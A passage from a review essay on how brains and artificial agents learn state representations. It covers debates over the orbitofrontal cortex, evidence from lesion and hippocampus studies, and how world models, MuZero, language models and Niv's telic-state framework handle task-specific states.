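That mixture is central to the longest-running dispute about the area. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that OFC neurons encode economic value, and many researchers came to see this as the area's main function. Wilson and colleagues reply that OFC neurons also encode location, satiety, uncertainty and taste, which a pure value signal wouldn't need. Padoa-Schioppa later suggested that the OFC computes values as they are needed instead of storing them. This is compatible with the state theory, since computing values this way requires information about the current state.

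Schuck and colleagues also suggest that value signals appear in the OFC because expected reward is often a hidden part of the state. This makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any signal could be part of some state. They respond that a useful set of states has to be small, so the OFC should not carry information that is irrelevant to a familiar task. Their comparison with events from two trials back tested this prediction, and the result was consistent with it.

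A 2022 study of rats, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, is harder to reconcile with the 2014 theory. Its analysis attributes the effects of silencing the OFC specifically to a weaker signal of outcome value. The link with learning fits the theory, but the value signal doesn't, because in the theory the OFC sends states to the learning system and other areas handle values.

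Lesion studies are ambiguous in a similar way. In *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning*, Capkova, Ainsworth and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from macaques that matched pictures by color or by shape, with the correct rule changing without warning. The three animals with OFC lesions updated the values of the rules more slowly after both rewards and errors. They may have learned more slowly, or they may have lost the separate hidden states for each rule. An animal with those states can switch rules without relearning anything. A model that only tracks rule values would fit this quick switching with a high learning rate, so losing the hidden states would look like a lower learning rate.

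### Lesions that spare passing fibers

The strongest evidence against the 2014 simulations concerns how surgeons made the lesions. Suction removes brain tissue along with any nerve fibers passing through it, whereas an injected toxin can kill the cells in an area and leave those fibers intact.

Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, used a toxin to destroy an average of 77% of the OFC in seven macaques. Over nine reversals, these monkeys switched between objects as quickly as controls. Three monkeys from earlier work, with suction lesions of similar size, were severely impaired. The researchers then removed only a narrow strip at the back of the OFC by suction in three animals, and this also impaired reversal. Damage to fibers, rather than the loss of the OFC itself, seems to have caused the classic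 deficit.

Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, identified one likely set of fibers. After removing the orbitofrontal cortex by suction on one side of the brain in three macaques, they found less of a marker for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex on that side. This neighboring area also contributes to reversal learning. The researchers did not test behavior, so the link between the lost fibers and the deficit is still indirect.

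In macaques, then, the reversal simulation explains a result that probably wasn't due to the OFC. Eldridge and colleagues note that toxin lesions of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, just beyond the OFC's outer edge, also spare this kind of reversal learning, which makes it less likely that the surgeons missed a crucial part of the OFC farther to the side. In *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, a 2020 study of nine macaques, learning reversals changed gray matter at the back of the OFC and in three other frontal regions, which suggests that a wider network supports reversal learning.

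By contrast, *Measuring discrimination- and reversal learning in mouse models within 4 days* reports that mice with toxin lesions of the OFC learned a first discrimination normally but needed more attempts to reverse it. The review *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* adds that many studies in rodents and New World monkeys find deficits after fiber-sparing lesions, though the deficits are often temporary. The theory may hold for reversal in some species but not others, which weakens the 2014 claim that the OFC has the same function in rats, monkeys and people.

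The macaques with toxin lesions did fail a test of devaluation. The monkeys had learned which objects hid each of two foods. After eating their fill of one food, healthy monkeys mostly avoided the objects that hid it, but the lesioned monkeys changed their choices much less. Wilson and colleagues can explain this because they count imagined states among those the OFC represents, and an animal choosing an object has to imagine the hidden food.

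### Building the map or using it?

Most devaluation experiments disable the OFC either permanently or during the final test, so they can't show whether the animal needs it to learn the links between cues and foods or only to use them. In *The role of the orbitofrontal cortex in creating cognitive maps*, Costa, Scholz and colleagues (2023) temporarily turned it off in 15 rats while they learned that one sound led to banana-flavored pellets and another to bacon-flavored ones. Another 13 rats served as controls. Once the OFC was working again, the researchers made one flavor unpleasant by pairing it with nausea, then played both sounds without food.

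The controls went to the food cup less for the sound that predicted the spoiled flavor. If the OFC were needed only to use the map during the test, the other group should have done the same. Instead, those rats had equally low responses to both sounds, as if both predicted the spoiled flavor. They weren't relying on simple habits, because habits would have kept responses to both sounds high.

Costa and colleagues reproduced this with a model in which the rats still build a map, but a blurred one. When the first sound comes with banana, the model also strengthens the link between the second sound and banana, by a fraction of the normal amount. If the fraction is zero, the links stay separate. The fitted fraction was higher for rats that had learned without the OFC.

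This result is a problem for the 2014 version of the theory. Wilson and colleagues had predicted that OFC damage would not impair credit assignment when an animal can perceive the difference between states, and rats can easily tell the two sounds apart. Their devaluation model also fails here, because it represents a lesion by switching off mental simulation, which would leave both sounds attractive. A defender could say that the expected flavor is hidden when the sound plays, so the rats had lost the distinction between two imagined states. That defense keeps the general idea but changes the OFC's role from recognizing the current state to learning distinct states.

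Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* describes an experiment that silenced the OFC while animals learned that one neutral cue followed another. After the second cue came to predict food, healthy animals also responded to the first, but the silenced group did not. NIDA IRP's *Hot Off the Press* (2020), a research bulletin from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes a study in which the OFC mattered only when animals had to combine or update maps, not when they used an established one.

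### The hippocampus's share

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is the brain area researchers most often associate with cognitive maps. In 2014, Wilson and colleagues gave it a limited role in their theory because hippocampal damage seemed to impair reversal only when states depended on location. Later work suggests a larger role. The 2024 dopamine study found that the way firing changes with the animal's expectations also depends on the hippocampus, so the OFC is not the only area that shapes these signals. *Offline orbitofrontal cortex reactivation depends on recency of place-reward changes* (2024) reported that activity reappeared in the OFC after a task, in coordination with replay, the hippocampus's repetition of earlier patterns.

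*Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation* (2025) reports that signals from the hippocampus hold back the formation of OFC cells that represent schemas, which are general maps that carry over to new problems of the same kind. For example, knowing one city's metro makes another easier to use. The hippocampus therefore does not simply give the OFC a finished map. It is unclear how far this finding applies to people, since *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* (2025) notes striking differences between rodents and primates in OFC activity.

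A 2025 review, *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making*, proposes how the areas might together learn the states that the 2014 model assumes. The OFC would compare sensory input with task states stored in the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex. It would then update the matching state, or create a new one if none matches, much as in latent-cause inference.

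Some evidence suggests that the OFC keeps the structure of earlier tasks available for new learning. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2026), rats took nine or ten sessions to learn to respond only when an odor differed from the previous one. With eight new odors and the same rule, they reached 80% correct in one session. When they later learned a conflicting rule, the OFC still represented the old one, and this helped them learn.

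## What does the argument imply for artificial agents?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a many-layered network on raw input, such as the pixels of a screen, so the network forms its own features while it learns which actions earn reward. In 2019, Niv credited it with breakthroughs in Go and Atari video games, but she raised two objections. The networks needed millions of iterations to learn their representations, so she thought they gave no insight into how people and animals learn theirs. They also couldn't flexibly take on a new task that required a different representation of the same inputs, such as hailing a taxi at a corner where they had only learned to cross the street.

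Her objections apply to the systems she cited. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed a separate network for each of 49 games and about 38 days of play per game. The professional tester it competed against had practiced each game for about two hours.

Niv also thought the study of brains could help machine learning. In *Learning State Representations*, the abstract of her 2017 talk, she suggested that researchers might soon read the brain's representations from its activity and find out how it learns them. She hoped that a theory of state learning would help with transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on one task to learn another. This hope also comes up in *Learning State Representations with Yael Niv* (2017), a TWIML interview recorded at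 the same conference.

Brain recordings have not yet provided such a method. Schuck's team decoded only states that they had defined and taught to the participants. Finding a representation that nobody has specified is much harder. Meanwhile, AI researchers developed their own ways of learning states. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026) describes the two fields as having diverged.

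### Where current agents get their states

An agent can learn useful features by predicting what will happen next. *Improving performance in SNN-based deep reinforcement learning via transition-aware embeddings* describes two methods that do this. The network in Ota and colleagues' method predicts the next observation. Fujimoto and colleagues' network compresses the current state and action into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the embedding of the next state.

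The network's prediction target affects what information it keeps. To predict the next camera image at a street corner, it has to represent the colors of the cars. A network that predicts an embedding of that image can leave color out, but its designers have to prevent it from leaving out everything, because an embedding that is always zero is perfectly predictable.

Researchers call a network a world model if it predicts the future well enough for an agent to plan or practice with it. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns to reconstruct its input and predict rewards, then improves its policy by practicing in the futures it predicts. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, though it had to be trained separately for each one.

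World models filter out less irrelevant detail than Niv's ideal would, but they can learn from every moment, even without reward. In 2019, Niv asked how this kind of learning helps people find what matters. For example, people seldom hear a barking dog when they cross a street, which suggests that barking is irrelevant to crossing.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced two months after Niv's article, learns a narrower model. It predicts rewards, the value of each situation and the moves its search will favor, without having to reconstruct the image. If the color of cars never affects those predictions, nothing in training pushes the network to represent it. MuZero therefore addresses the problem of too much information more directly than DreamerV3. It resembles McCallum's method, which splits states only when doing so helps predict reward. But MuZero may also discard details that only a later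 task requires, such as the roof light that helps someone find a taxi.

When the present input lacks necessary information, an agent needs memory. As *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners in Restless Bandit Problems* explains, the hidden units of a recurrent network receive the network's activity from the previous time step, so they can carry a summary of the past. In Butter's reversal task, such a network could tell the two hidden states apart. Without the recurrent connections, it would have the same limitation as Wilson's lesioned model. The summary has a fixed size and tends to leave out details that didn't help during training. Many agents combine memory with prediction. DreamerV3's world model, for example, is recurrent.

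Language models can form a task representation from instructions or a few examples without changing their weights, the connection strengths set by training. They can draw on all the text in their context window, the amount they can process at once, and they give different parts of it more or less influence on each new word. A model can therefore use the same description of a street corner for crossing the street or for hailing a taxi, depending on the request. This helps with both of Niv's problems, because the model can give irrelevant details little influence and use earlier text to supply missing context, as long as that text is still in the window.

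Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, looked for this kind of change inside language models. They gave the models long sequences of familiar words, such as "apple" and "bird", ordered by random walks on an invented grid. Once a sequence was long enough, the models' representations shifted from reflecting the words' usual meanings to reflecting their positions on the grid.

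### Do the 2019 objections still hold?

Park's experiment is a direct counterexample to the claim that a network can't represent the same inputs in a new way for a new task. The claim was already too broad in 2019. Niv cited *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) for it, but in that paper Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many related tasks until it could learn new ones of the same kind with its weights fixed. The objection still applies to agents such as MuZero that train on a single reward, because they generally need more training when the goal changes.

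The objection about millions of iterations has weakened too. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, reached a median of 109% of the human score on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. This was roughly 1/500 of the play the 2015 program used, and about as much practice as the human tester had. One of the main changes was training the network to predict its next embedding as well as rewards and values. This supports Niv's broader argument, because a better way of learning representations greatly reduced the experience the agent needed.

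Two hours of Atari still involves about 100,000 decisions. Meister (2022), in *Learning fast and slow*, reports that animals learn to escape from puzzle boxes after 5 to 20 successful trials. A cat might try several hundred actions in five minutes and has to identify the one that opens the door, which takes about 8 bits of information, enough to pick one option out of 256. Twenty trials with 300 actions each would come to 6,000 actions, so the cat's advantage over EfficientZero is smaller when measured in actions than in trials. The cat also knows how to use its paws before it enters the box, while EfficientZero starts each game with an untrained network.

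Language models can pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on trillions of words. Niv's objection was about the experience needed to learn representations, so this training should count, and if it does, the objection still holds. A fair comparison would also have to count what people learn in childhood and what they inherit through evolution, and nobody has a good way to convert either into a number of trials.

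Deep networks may still offer insight into animal learning even if they learn more slowly than animals. Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind argued in a keynote, whose abstract appears in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), that deep reinforcement learning gives neuroscientists new tools and hypotheses for studying how learning and representation interact.

In a later study of mice, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, simple models with fixed states could not reproduce the different ways in which individual mice learned a task, but a deep network model could. The deep network model also matched how dopamine signals in part of the striatum changed over training, including how early signals predicted later ones. The result supports Niv's view that models need to explain how representations change, but it suggests that deep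 networks can help explain this.

### States that depend on goals

Niv took a different approach in a later paper with Nadav Amir and Angela Langdon. *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) proposes that states come from the learner's goals, whereas most theories assume that a task has a true set of states that the learner has to find or approximate.

They start with experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the same policy can lead to different experiences, they consider probability distributions over them. A goal is a preference ordering over these distributions, so for any two, it specifies whether the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. A telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end" or "purpose", is a class of distributions that are equally good for the goal:

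$$\mathcal{S}_g=\Delta(\mathcal{H})\,/\sim_g$$

Here Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, and ~g means "equally good for goal g". The slash means that the goal divides the set into classes, and an agent doesn't need to distinguish between members of the same class.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates the idea with six routes from someone's home to a park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good and belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the same routes split into two telic states depending on whether they pass a café, even though the streets haven't changed.

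In this framework, an agent learns by making its behavior statistically closer to a desired telic state. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café and the person picks a route at random for each walk. The chance of passing the café on ten walks in a row is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The distance between the person's policy and the telic state of always passing the café is log₂3, or 1.58 bits per walk. Choosing only the two café routes reduces this distance to zero.

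### What the rat data show

Amir and colleagues applied the framework to rats in the odor-guided choice task. They considered goals of this form:

$$g_\beta(h)=\beta_1(N_{\text{big}}-N_{\text{small}})+\beta_2(N_{\text{short}}-N_{\text{long}})+\beta_3(N_{\text{right}}-N_{\text{left}})$$

The N's count how often each reward size, delay and choice of side occurred in experience h. The weights β show how much each difference matters, and their squares add up to 1. For each rat, the researchers found the weights that gave the highest average score per trial. They did the same for simulated rats that received the same odors but chose wells at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights than the simulated ones for big rewards and short delays, but not for the right-hand side.

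This is weaker evidence about the rats' goals than about the rewards they got. Because the score is a weighted sum, the best weights are always proportional to the rat's average results. For example, a rat might get 0.3 more big rewards than small ones per trial and 0.4 more short delays than long ones, with no preference for either side. Its best weights would then be 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The analysis therefore shows that the rats got large and early rewards more often than chance would predict, but not that they divided their experience into telic states.

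The researchers also chose the family of goals by hand, so the analysis could not find a goal outside it, such as exploring the wells. The framework takes the possible observations and actions as given. The paper acknowledges that this "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining perception and action, and suggests that goals may shape those too.

### Do agents discover states or construct them?

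The proposal is in tension with Niv's causal criterion from 2019. By that standard, a learner can get its states wrong by overlooking a real cause, and more evidence can correct the mistake. According to the 2025 paper, telic states are "not discovered or inferred but rather constructed", and more observations don't necessarily make an agent more certain which state it is in.

In both accounts, states depend on the task, but the two group different things. Niv's criterion groups present situations by what will happen if the learner acts. Telic states group whole courses of experience by how desirable they are. For a pedestrian who wants to get home, arriving safely and going to the hospital belong to different telic states, but the pedestrian can't tell from this distinction whether a car is coming. That information has to come from a model of the environment, which the 2025 paper assumes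 the agent already has. The paper also describes how an agent could choose actions using only an estimate of its current telic state, but says that this loses information and may not be optimal.

Telic states can therefore explain which outcomes are worth telling apart, but the learner still has to find out what causes them. The same problem affects one of the paper's predictions, which concerns a rat that gets food only after visiting several places in order, within certain time limits. The paper predicts that an agent with telic states would learn this task faster than one that learns its features from reward. This assumes that the rat has a "sufficiently detailed representation of its own goal", but a hungry rat's goal is food. If that goal already includes the order and the time limits, the rat knows the solution. Otherwise, it has to learn them from experience.

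### What happens when the goal changes?

Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, ask how finely an agent should divide its experience if its goals may change and it can alter its behavior only a little at a time. They call a set of telic states controllable if the agent can reach all of them through a series of limited changes to its policy. If it can't reach one of them this way, their algorithm adds an intermediate state. In the 2025 paper's chess example, checkmate is too distant a goal to guide a player's first moves, but controlling the center is close enough to do so. Niv is not an author of either paper, though the 2025 one acknowledges her feedback.

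The 2024 paper tests the algorithm on a simulated agent that takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to end up in a region centered at 2 and avoid one centered at −2. The agent can change its policy by at most 1 bit per step. According to the paper, moving the target to 2.5 puts it out of reach until the algorithm adds an intermediate state.

The published numbers don't show that the agent needed intermediate goals, though adding them may still be a good idea. The agent's new policy has an average step of 1.37, which would take it to about 41 after 30 steps, far beyond the target. Under the paper's formulas, a policy with an average step of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.6 would already be good enough. It would make the agent about 14 percentage points more likely to reach the target than the region it wants to avoid, and the paper requires a difference of only 10. It would also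 need only 0.28 bits per step.

Keeping only what the present task needs can also cause problems when goals change. Someone who remembers only that all six routes reached the park can't say which ones passed a café, so they have to explore the routes again when they want coffee. The 2025 paper notes that representations learned from reward may adapt poorly when the reward moves, and suggests that telic states would adapt more easily as long as the goal stays the same. When the goal itself changes, old telic states can also adapt poorly.

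Using one large set of states for every task would require far more states than keeping a separate set for each. Suppose a learner has five tasks, and each depends on its own pair of yes-or-no features. Each task needs four states, so five separate sets contain 20 states, while a single set for all the tasks needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This difference supports Niv's view that states should be specific to a task. But the learner must know which task it is doing, and it must still have access to features it ignored before.

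A practical compromise is to store detailed experience and form small sets of states from it when a task requires them, as McCallum's program did. A language model can do something similar with the text in its context window. People can look again if the taxi is still there, but Jaskir's memory results suggest that they may have trouble using details they ignored.
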